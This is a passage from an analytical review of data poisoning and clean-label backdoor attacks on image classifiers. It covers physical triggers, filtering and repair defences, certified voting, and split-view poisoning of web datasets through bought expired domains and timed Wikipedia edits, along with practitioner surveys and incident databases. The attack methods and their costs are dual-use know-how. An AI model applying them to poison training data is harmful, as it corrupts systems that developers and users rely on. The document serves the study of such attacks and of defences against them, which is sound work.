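(1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ)

Suppose two views of a car have features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An attacker who has only the first view might surround it with poison images at (−1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, −2). The second view lies outside that triangle, so the classifier can still get it right. If the attacker instead centers the triangle on the average of the two views, (0, 0), it moves one unit to the left and contains both. Views that are farther apart could still fall outside it.

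The researchers used photographs of rotating cars, taken every three or four degrees. They chose the 14 cars that the clean models classified with over 90% accuracy and tried to make the victim's model classify them as frogs. They gave the attacker between one and ten evenly spaced views of a car and tested the attack on the remaining views.

With a frozen extractor and five views, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.6% of the unseen pictures, over 16 percentage points more than with one view, and still needed only five poison images. Against end-to-end fine-tuning, using five views instead of one added 12 points. With five views, Bullseye Polytope did 14 points better than the convex polytope attack and ran 59 times faster.

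This result is much better for the attacker than the mirror test suggests, but the conditions were easier than on a street. Five evenly spaced views are 72 degrees apart, so every unseen picture was within 36 degrees of one the attacker had. The test varied the viewing angle of cars in an existing photo collection, so it does not show whether an attacker could photograph a car one day and fool a different camera on another day in different weather.

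### Real objects as triggers

A backdoor attacker can't add a digital patch if a camera feeds pictures straight to the classifier. The attacker can use a real object instead, though its size, position and lighting will vary between pictures. Earlier studies of physical triggers mostly used mislabelled training images. BadNets, for example, could fool a sign classifier with a real Post-it note on a stop sign.

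Dao and colleagues wanted to do this with correct labels and without the object appearing in any poison image. They photographed ten volunteers with accessories such as sunglasses and fake beards, and cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. They added public photographs to make a face-recognition task with 100 people and an animal task with 46 species. For each trigger, the attacker altered about 30 images, or 10% of the intended class, changing each pixel by up to 16/255.

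Their strongest method builds on the gradient matching in *Sleeper Agent*. It computes the adversarial gradient from photographs of the real object and makes the poison images work on snapshots of the surrogate from different stages of training. They also tried a cheaper method that moves the average features of the poison images toward the average features of the trigger photographs:

minimise ‖average f(trigger photographs) − average f(poison images)‖²

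They compared both with attacks that use false labels. These are the success rates when the victim fine-tuned the whole network:

| Training images | Sunglasses | Fake beard | Tennis ball | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, digital copy of the object pasted in | 17% | 60% | 27% | 1% |
| False labels, photographs of the real object | 99.5% | 100% | 73% | 56% |
| Correct labels, gradient matching | 99% | 100% | 75% | 62% |
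| Correct labels, feature averages | 99% | 100% | 59% | 32% |

The pasted copies did poorly even with false labels. A network that learns one fixed picture of a tennis ball doesn't reliably respond to real balls that vary in size and position, so success with a digital patch is weak evidence about physical triggers. Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, which also relied on a pasted copy, succeeded at most 1% of the time in these tests.

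Gradient matching with correct labels did about as well as mislabelled photographs of the real object. Dao and colleagues argue that the altered images train the model on features common to many views of the trigger, whereas a few mislabelled photographs can't cover that variation. In a separate test, their method beat *Sleeper Agent* by 74% to 63% for the tennis ball and 66% to 51% for the phone. Saha and colleagues' original hidden-trigger attack reached about 1% and 0.1%.

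However, Dao and colleagues measured success on all the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to make the poison images. If the attack worked on every photograph in that half, its success rate on the others would be 51% for the tennis ball and 23% for the phone. The true rates are probably higher, but the paper's main results don't separate the two groups. The overlap also weakens the comparison with attacks that use false labels if, as seems likely, those attacks used only about 30 trigger photographs.

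The main results also cover only one randomly chosen pair of classes per trigger. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, tested five pairs for each of two triggers. With 10% of the intended class poisoned at a limit of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 98–100% of the time with sunglasses. With the tennis ball, its success rate ranged from 10% when the intended class was "mongoose" to 36% for "tapir". At 8/255, the rates for sunglasses ranged from 0% to 98%. The later method is stronger, but its 75% success rate with the tennis ball may also reflect a favourable pair.

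The victim's own data can help an attacker. For one pair of people in that study, just adding correctly labelled photographs of the second person in sunglasses caused the model to misidentify the first person in sunglasses 81.5% of the time. This failed completely for the other four pairs. Dao, Le and colleagues think the second person's ordinary photographs already included eyeglasses that resembled the trigger, so the network had begun to associate glasses with that person.

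Physical triggers also carry a risk for the attacker, because everyday objects can set off the backdoor by accident. In the earlier study, models sometimes output the intended class for the wrong object, or for a person other than the attacker. If a face-recognition system starts misidentifying employees who happen to wear glasses, someone may report the fault before the attacker uses the backdoor. Dao, Le and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss to make the model respond less to other people wearing the trigger.

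## Experiments with defences

In nearly all the experiments so far, the victim trained on the pictures without screening them. A more careful developer can filter the pictures before training, change the training procedure, split the data among many models that vote, or inspect and repair the finished model. Checking the pictures by eye doesn't work well. In a test cited by *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the altered images that had correct labels.

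### Filtering by nearest neighbours

In feature-collision and polytope attacks, a poison image lies among images of the target's true class, so its neighbours in feature space mostly have a different label from its own. Peri and colleagues built a filter called Deep k-NN on this fact. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k other images with the closest feature vectors.
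3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Drop the image if its own label isn't the most common one.

Suppose five poison images labelled "ship" lie among frog images. If k is 3, a poison image's three nearest neighbours may all be other poison images, so the filter keeps it. If k is 10, at most four neighbours can be poison images. The other six or more are clean and nearly all frogs, so the filter removes the image. The developer doesn't know how many poison images there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class. A much larger k removes too many clean images.

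The filter was tested only on sets of poison images that had fooled an undefended model. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 convex polytope images along with 4.3% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded afterwards, and accuracy hardly changed.

The feature-collision result covers only 16 attacks, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. As a control, Peri and colleagues dropped 10% of the images at random. This stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks, so some of those attacks were fragile even without the filter.

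Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with Bullseye Polytope, on the same task with 500 training pictures and a frozen extractor. The table gives attack success rates:

| k | Convex polytope, 5 poison images | Bullseye Polytope, 5 poison images | Bullseye Polytope, 10 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37% | 42.5% | 58% |
| 1 | 7% | 20.5% | 49% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0% | 26.5% |
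| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

To stop a Bullseye Polytope attack whose five poison images made up 1% of the data, the filter discarded about 26 pictures, or 5%. It dropped 19 to 24 clean pictures at every k above 1, so it would probably drop about as many if there were no attack. Losing 4% of the clean data had little effect on accuracy in Peri and colleagues' tests. But the filter drops the pictures least typical of their class, which a developer may particularly want the model to learn.

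The filter also needs enough clean images of the target's true class to outvote the poison images. Peri and colleagues found that protection weakened when that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, but duplicating its images fixed this. Aghakhani and colleagues tried target images of flowers, which belonged to none of the training classes. With k at 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, and stopping it completely required discarding more than 70 of the 500 images.

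*SAGE* tested the Deep k-NN filter on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images. The filter found only 65 to 219 of Bullseye Polytope's images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 95–100% to 0–20%. A filter can apparently stop a polytope attack without catching every poison image.

The results for gradient matching are harder to trust. The attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%, although the filter found at most 56 of the 500 poison images. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 90%, but the filter removed fewer than 250 of 50,000 images, far too few to explain the loss. The defended models were probably trained with different settings from the undefended ones, which may also have weakened the attack.

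*SAGE* introduces a method that did better. It compares every training image with 22 that an expert has already checked: two clean images from each class and two confirmed poison images. In every triggerless test on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poison images while discarding no more than 2% of the data. Attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. However, a developer who has two confirmed poison images already knows about the attack, and discovering it is much of the difficulty.

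### Spectral signatures

The spectral signatures filter, from 2018, looks for a group of images that differ from the rest of their class in the same way. For each class, it finds the direction in which the images' feature vectors vary most. It then scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction and removes the highest-scoring images.

Suppose a class has 800 clean images and 100 poison images, and the two groups' averages are 6 units apart along one feature. If each group has a variance of 1 along that feature, the whole class has a variance of about 4.6. The filter uses this direction if no other has a larger variance. The class average is 0.67 units from the centre of the clean group, so a typical poison image scores (6 − 0.67)², or about 28, while an image at the centre of the clean group scores 0.4. But if the images have a variance of 9 along another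 feature, such as background colour, the filter uses that direction instead, and the poison images' scores no longer stand out.

Saha and colleagues tried the filter on their hidden-trigger attack, with these same numbers of clean and poison images. They specified which class contained the poison images and had the filter flag 135 images. In eight of ten pairs of classes, it flagged no poison images. In the other two, it flagged 55 and 8. Picking 135 images at random would catch 15 on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. In those pairs, the poison images must have been closer to the average than many clean images were, along the direction the filter used.

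*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, extends this to feature collision. It argues that these poison images evade label checks and plain spectral filters because they lie on or near the region occupied by ordinary data. Deep k-NN's results show that such images can still be detectable, because they may lie among ordinary images with a different label.

*SAGE* also compared filters and related defences on backdoors whose triggers do appear in the training images. Each attack altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the target class. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two groups and discards the smaller one.

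| Defence | Narcissus: attack success | Narcissus: accuracy | *Wicked Oddities* with a patch: attack success | *Wicked Oddities* with a patch: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 54% | 7% | 55% |
| *SAGE* | 13% | 93% | 27% | 95% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but had no effect on the patch attack. A developer has to choose a filter without knowing which attack to expect, so a filter's best result is a poor measure of the protection it would give. FLARE, which compares activations across all layers, stopped both attacks, but the resulting model misclassified almost half of all ordinary pictures.

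### Changing how the model trains

Data augmentation is the easiest precaution to adopt, because developers already use it to raise accuracy. Stronger versions than the usual flips and crops blend two training pictures and their labels, or paste part of one picture into another, so the network rarely trains on a poison image in its original form. But some attacks withstand augmentation, and Turner and colleagues' backdoor with four corner marks worked better with augmentation than without it.

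Adversarial training, the defence against evasion attacks, makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes by training it on pictures altered to increase the loss as much as possible. Collision and polytope attacks depend on that sensitivity, which was the factor of 20 in the toy extractor. Peri and colleagues gave the victim an extractor adversarially trained with changes of up to 8/255, and 98.6% of convex polytope attacks failed without any filtering. However, accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 85%, compared with 94% for the same architectures with normal training. The attacker's surrogates probably had normal training and so differed from the victim's network, which may make the protection look better than it is.

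A developer can instead add random noise to the training pictures. Noise larger than the attacker's changes can hide them, but it also hides fine detail in the clean pictures. The trade-off is similar to that of adversarial training, except that random noise isn't aimed at the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

With gradient limits, before each weight update the developer shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds noise to the total. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. This reduces the influence of images with unusually long gradients, such as those that Souri and colleagues chose for *Sleeper Agent*. But rare clean images can also have long gradients, so the network learns less from them too. Because the limit applies to each image separately, the gradients of 500 poison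 images still add up if they point the same way. Enough noise to hide their combined effect would also hide much of what the network could learn from clean data.

### Guarantees from voting

Filters and training changes are supported by evidence that they stopped particular attacks, while certified defences have a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the model's output for a given image.

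The simplest kind splits the training images into separate groups, trains one model on each group and outputs the class that gets the most votes from the models. A fixed rule assigns each image to a group based only on that image, so adding an image can't move any of the others. Each added poison image therefore affects only one model.

Suppose 60 of 100 models vote "frog" for a test picture and 40 vote "ship". An attacker who changes nine of the frog votes to "ship" makes the result 51 to 49, so "frog" still wins. Ten changed votes produce a tie. Adding fewer than ten poison images therefore can't reverse the result, however cleverly the attacker designs them. In general, r added images can't change the winner if its lead is more than 2r votes. (If the attacker alters an image already in the dataset, the rule may assign it to a different group. One altered image can then affect two models.)

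The largest possible lead is the number of models, which limits how many poison images a certificate can cover:

| Poison images added | Lead required | CIFAR-10 images per model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 10 votes | About 4,500 |
| 20 | More than 40 votes | About 1,200 |
| 500 | More than 1,000 votes | About 50 |

The last column assumes that every model votes for the same class, so real certificates need more models and leave each with fewer images. Certifying against five poison images, the number used in the main polytope experiments, looks practical. Certifying against 20, which is enough for Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger, is harder. Certifying against the 500 used in the standard benchmark's from-scratch test would leave each model with about five images per class, too few to learn CIFAR-10 well without other data.

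The guarantee also ensures only that the vote would be the same without the poison images, not that the vote is correct. If the models share a pre-trained extractor, the proof doesn't cover poison images in the extractor's training data. The protection is also weaker for borderline images, because their votes are close, and Xu and colleagues found that these were the easiest targets to attack.

### Repairing a trained model

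A company that downloads a finished model can't filter its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model classify pictures of other classes as a given class. It repeats this search for every class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, the method treats that patch as a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it.

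Neural Cleanse flagged no class when Zeng and colleagues tested it on a model with their Narcissus backdoor. The Narcissus trigger covers the whole picture, while Neural Cleanse is designed to find a small patch. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the model briefly. At best, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 91%. A third method, I-BAU, alternates between finding a trigger and training the model to ignore it. Its results varied erratically over 100 rounds, and over time it also began to remove features the model needed to recognise ordinary pictures.

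Later tests also found Narcissus hard to remove without ruining the model. In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences against five attacks, with Narcissus as the clean-label one. On CIFAR-100, the defences that reduced its success rate the most left models with single-digit accuracy. Trap and Replace gave a better compromise, with 22% attack success and 53% accuracy. Some defences did serious harm even without an attack, when CIFAR-100 models averaged 40% accuracy after I-BAU and 82% with a gentler method. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some of them can do.

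Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, separate finding the backdoor's target class from removing the backdoor. For each class, they train a small add-on to the model, called a low-rank adapter, that pushes the model toward that class. If the model already contains a shortcut to the class, the adapter should need only a small change that is well aligned with the existing weights. They do this once with clean pictures and once with pictures generated from the model itself, and are more confident in the result when the two agree.

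This method works well for backdoors with many false labels. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, it ranked the right class first in 87% of models. At 1%, its shortlist contained the right class only 42% of the time, even though the shortlist averaged about three of the ten classes.

Narcissus was even harder to detect. On three of four CIFAR-10 networks, neither adapter test ranked the intended class first. A backdoor with false labels forces the network to link pictures of other classes to the intended class, which leaves an unusual pattern in the weights. Narcissus uses correctly labelled pictures and a trigger made of the intended class's own features, so that class looks much like any other.

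Once Arazzi and Nocera supplied the right class, removal mostly worked:

| Network | Attack success after repair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.5% | −4.0 points |
| VGG-19 | 0.2% | −4.9 points |
| DenseNet | 8.7% | −1.9 points |
| ViT (a transformer) | 0% | −14.0 points |

Repairing all ten classes as a precaution lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 22 points and left the attack on the VGG-19 fully effective. Arazzi and Nocera instead draw up a shortlist of two to four classes, repair each in turn and keep the repair that makes the attack fail. The shortlist contained the right class on three networks but not on the VGG-19, where the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. Choosing from the shortlist also requires measuring the attack's success, which is hard in their scenario because the auditor doesn't have the trigger. Some of the test models were also weak,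 such as the ViT, which was only 52% accurate before any repair.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests used poison images from an attacker who had not tried to evade the defence. An attacker who knows which property the defence measures can take it into account when making the images, so the measured protection is closer to a best case than an average. Aghakhani and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know about the filters, and they expect that one who did could do better.

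Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unnatural fine detail in pictures. It caught every picture with the original Narcissus trigger but only 59% of those with a version designed to evade it. The new version still succeeded 90% of the time, but they tested it with 400 poison images instead of 25, so a detector that can't stop an attacker may still force them to control more of the data.

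Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. About 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet dataset. Most used attacks with false labels. Research on evasion had a similar problem. Peri and colleagues note that stronger attacks later cut accuracy to nearly zero under most defences that relied on hiding gradients. Certificates don't have this weakness, because their proofs cover every attacker within the stated budget.

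### What this implies for risk

Success rates from undefended models overstate the danger to a developer who takes suitable precautions, at least for attacks that use a few poison images on a frozen extractor. Deep k-NN stopped nearly all of these attacks in two studies. The evidence that defences work against clean-label backdoors is much weaker, since filters that stopped one attack missed another. For *Witches' Brew* and other gradient-matching attacks on models trained from scratch, the tests in *SAGE* leave it unclear how much of the protection came from the filters.

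The value of a defence also depends on how rare attacks are. Arazzi and Nocera's two adapter tests both flagged the same class as suspect in 25% of clean models and about 70% of models with false-label backdoors. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, checking 1,000 models would give about 7 genuine alarms and 248 false ones. Going by their tests on clean models, repairing a model after a false alarm would lower its accuracy by about 2.7 points. Filters have a similar drawback because they discard clean pictures from every dataset, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

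None of these experiments measured how many developers use any of the defences. They also give little idea of how long the defences would take to run in routine use, because only about 5% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed reported running times. When Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences themselves, three failed to finish within ten hours.

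## Evidence from real training pipelines: data access, surveys and incidents

An outsider who wants to poison a real dataset must first get the poisoned images into it, a step that researchers skip in laboratory experiments. How many images would get in depends on where organisations obtain their data and who can change it before it reaches them.

### How many pictures come from one source

Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. For each class, the largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), averaging about 8. The five largest sources together supplied 20 to 36.

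Someone who controlled the largest source for a class could therefore alter roughly a tenth of the results. Most attackers would control less, because a person who uploads a few pictures to a big photo site can't change the rest of the site. An attacker could also spread pictures over several sites, but would still have to get them into the search results. The count covers only the first 100 results, far fewer than CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, and the shares may differ further down the list.

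Even a tenth of a class can be a tiny part of a dataset. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so a tenth of one class is about 130 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that most poisoning papers assume a far larger share. Geiping and colleagues, for example, altered 0.05% of ImageNet, five times as much.

A tenth of a class is enough for some attacks, though. With that budget, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a known extractor in the benchmark's transfer test. Zeng and colleagues also altered a tenth of a class, 50 images, in Tiny-ImageNet. The count is a more serious obstacle for attacks like the one on ImageNet, which used about half of a class.

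### Buying the addresses behind a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found a way to control many more pictures. The maintainers of many large datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, instead of the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Each user then downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a listed website's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users see different pictures from those the maintainers saw.

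This attacker can't change the labels or add addresses to the list. But the list is public, so the attacker knows which addresses to buy and doesn't have to hope that a scraper will find the pictures.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 to see which had expired. They then calculated how many images $1,000 would buy if the attacker started with the domains that cost the least per image:

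| Dataset | Images | Each image comes with | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | A person's name | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | A person's name | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | A person's name | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | A caption | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | A caption | 1.19% | 0.12% |
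| LAION-400M | 408 million | A caption | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | A caption | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | A caption | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | A caption | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | A caption | 0.29% | 0.01% |

(The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%, apparently based on earlier prices.) An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60.

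Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M was released during Carlini and colleagues' research, and that day an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its maintainers had taken almost a year to collect it.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

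### Which of these datasets train image classifiers?

Only the three face datasets give each picture a single class label, as most of the attacks in earlier sections assume. They are also the smallest and oldest of the ten. At the shares in the table, $1,000 would buy about 190 pictures in PubFig, 610 in FaceScrub and 4,400 in VGG Face. Zeng and colleagues needed only three altered images for their backdoor on PubFig, but all three showed the same person. Whether an attacker could buy three pictures of the right person depends on which domains have expired.

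Developers use the seven captioned datasets to train image generators and models such as CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with each class name. To test an attack on this kind of classification, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, all at web addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. The replaced pictures made up 0.00025% of the data, far less than the 0.01% from the Google Images calculation. The test covered ten classes and one trained model, so the 60% is imprecise.

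However, split-view poisoning makes clean-label methods largely unnecessary. An attacker who owns an image's web address can replace the image completely, and the maintainers won't check it again. To make a face-recognition system mistake Bob for Alice, the attacker can put a photograph of Bob at an address labelled "Alice". Carlini and colleagues note that poison images in unchecked datasets don't need to look harmless. Feature collision or a clean-label backdoor would help this attacker only if the victim compares the images with their labels after downloading them.

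### Timed edits

Carlini and colleagues' second method, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from regular copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia copies its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, using a program that works through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can estimate when the program will reach an article from how long it took to get there last time. Predictions made this way were mostly right to within 30 minutes. If the attacker edits the article just before the program arrives, the copy will keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reverses it.

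Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of records on how quickly Wikipedia editors reversed changes to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates don't account for bans and edit limits, which would stop anyone from poisoning that many articles at once. The researchers made no edits themselves.

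This danger mainly affects language models, which train on Wikipedia's text. It affects image classifiers only indirectly, through datasets that list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

### What dataset maintainers changed

The simplest protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. If the maintainers publish a hash for each picture, the downloading program can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

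Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the later version of their paper, six datasets came with image hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check is optional, so it protects only users who turn it on.

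None of these changes covers the three face datasets. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. VGG Face has no hashes. COYO-700M has fingerprints that tolerate small changes, and an attacker can learn to fool them. After Carlini and colleagues first released their paper, three more large datasets appeared without hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or waiting a day for corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't mention any change to the schedule.

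Checking hashes also discards many harmless pictures. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, and a strict check rejects those along with any poisoned ones.

A hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainers listed it. In most clean-label papers, the attacker posts the poison images before anyone collects them, so the maintainers would hash them along with the rest and the check would pass.

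### Looking for tampering in two datasets

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they examined every domain with more than ten images. One fit this description, and it belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

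The CC3M result is stronger because the researchers compared exact file contents, which reveals even changes too small to see. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original pictures, so they searched by similarity. That search could have missed small changes, which are typical of clean-label attacks. Neither search could find poison images posted before the datasets were released.

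### What practitioners worry about

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which single attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six model theft and four backdoors. The full set of published answers adds up to 29, not 28. Researchers often cite this result as a reason to study poisoning. Poisoning led model theft by only four answers, but Schwarzschild and colleagues write that companies fear it "significantly more" than other threats.

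The interviews measured concern, which is a poor guide to exposure. A company can worry about poisoning while training only on pictures from its own cameras, or train on scraped pictures without considering the risk. Only five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One financial company said it was worried that its product recommendations could be manipulated in the same way, which is a reasonable fear but has little to do with altered photographs.

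Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Those who said yes were not measurably more concerned about any particular attack than the others, but those who knew more about machine-learning security were generally more concerned. Concern may therefore come from reading about attacks rather than from being attacked.

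In the same survey, 24 participants (17.3%) reported a circumvention, but many of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as stolen computing resources. Only two described poisoning. One wrote that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner firm's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

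Neither account resembles a clean-label attack. The insiders in the second could choose the labels, so they did not need one. A third participant had seen something "kind of like a poisoning attack" when one family of malware flooded the training data and made a model worse, but attributed this to a badly configured filter.

### Who can reach the training data

In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners, recruited between April and July 2023, who could access their training data, their models and the inputs to those models. Only 6.6%, or about 18 people, said outsiders could access the training data, while 71.6% said outsiders could not. The rest gave no answer or a different one. A backdoor attacker also needs access to the test input, and only 4.7% of participants reported that outsiders had access to both.

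These figures could overstate the risk, because access may mean permission to read the data but not change it. They could also understate it, because a company can restrict access to its own database and still fill it with pictures from the web. Among the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from those sources.

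Grosse and colleagues compare the share of data from public sources, which they call "alterable", with the share that attackers alter in research papers. Their survey doesn't measure how much data an outsider could alter, and no attacker controls all public data. If a company takes 60% of its pictures from the web and an attacker controls one in a thousand of those, the attacker controls 0.06% of the training data. In an earlier survey by Cinà and colleagues, 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered 10–30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues are therefore right that many papers assume too much access, and their comparison probably understates the gap between assumed and real access.

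Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other organisations. Restricting access to their own data doesn't protect them from a backdoor already in those models, so their exposure depends partly on training data they never saw.

### What self-selected samples can show

Most of these participants volunteered. Grosse and colleagues recruited for both surveys through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups for practitioners, including one devoted to a toolkit for defending against attacks. In the 2022 survey, nine people declined after seeing the questions because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work. Another declined because of confidentiality. Kumar and colleagues' sample excluded startups, and 22 of its 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care.

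Such samples can show that some companies let outsiders access their training data and that at least one participant reported sabotaged labels, but they can't show how common these things are. Grosse and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the later survey, but the formula assumes a random sample and doesn't account for people who never saw the questionnaire or refused to answer it.

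The results also cover all kinds of AI, and image classifiers may be a small part of that. More than half of the participants in the later survey worked with data that had at most 1,000 values per example, while even a tiny CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Participants could report only attacks they had noticed, and targeted poisoning is hard to notice.

### Incident records

The updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) counts nine AI incident databases as of July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, held more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database held more than 1,500. Most of the nine rely on news coverage rather than on reports from the organisations affected. They also mix attacks with accidents, unfair decisions and the use of AI to harm others.

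AI incident records are hard to search for one type of attack. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that most reports in the AI Incident Database have only basic details such as a title, a date and the company involved. The fields for technical causes and the attacker's intent are optional and often empty. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 188 of the more than 750 incidents then recorded had been classified under the scheme that covers technical causes. A news story about a face-recognition error would rarely contain enough detail to tell poisoned training data from an ordinary mistake.

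Databases of attacks have a different problem, because they list researchers' demonstrations alongside crimes. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, rates the poisoning of training data as realized, the highest of the three. But the entry covers any change to training data or labels, so a crude attack on a chatbot is enough to justify the rating. The site's case studies list split-view poisoning as an exercise. They also include a scenario from the security company Trend Micro about how an attacker could poison a model's development pipeline.

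Counts drawn from these sources can therefore be misleading. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) studied 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, partly from *ATLAS*. Krawczyk and colleagues cite them for the finding that convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier, are among the most attacked models, but that may only reflect what researchers like to test. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 attacks in an *ATLAS* dataset, although Bieringer and colleagues count only 31 case studies there.

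A memorandum from an Israeli research institute has the same problem. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, presents four "prominent real-world" cases. One of them is the work on LAION and Wikipedia by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned no public data. Another is a research study of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. MITRE's early *Case Studies Page* has 11 entries, of which two are labelled as poisoning. The table sorts the cases from these two lists and the 2022 survey:

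| Case | System | Kind of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Chatbot | Crude: users sent it offensive messages |
| VirusTotal | Shared collection of malware samples | Crude: someone uploaded altered copies of malware |
| Labelling staff, reported in 2022 | Not stated | Crude: insiders stalled or sabotaged the labels |
| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | Language models and Wikipedia | Crude: a Russian-linked network spread manipulated text |
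| LAION and Wikipedia, 2023 | Captioned pictures and text | Demonstration by researchers |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Medical dosing model | Demonstration by researchers |

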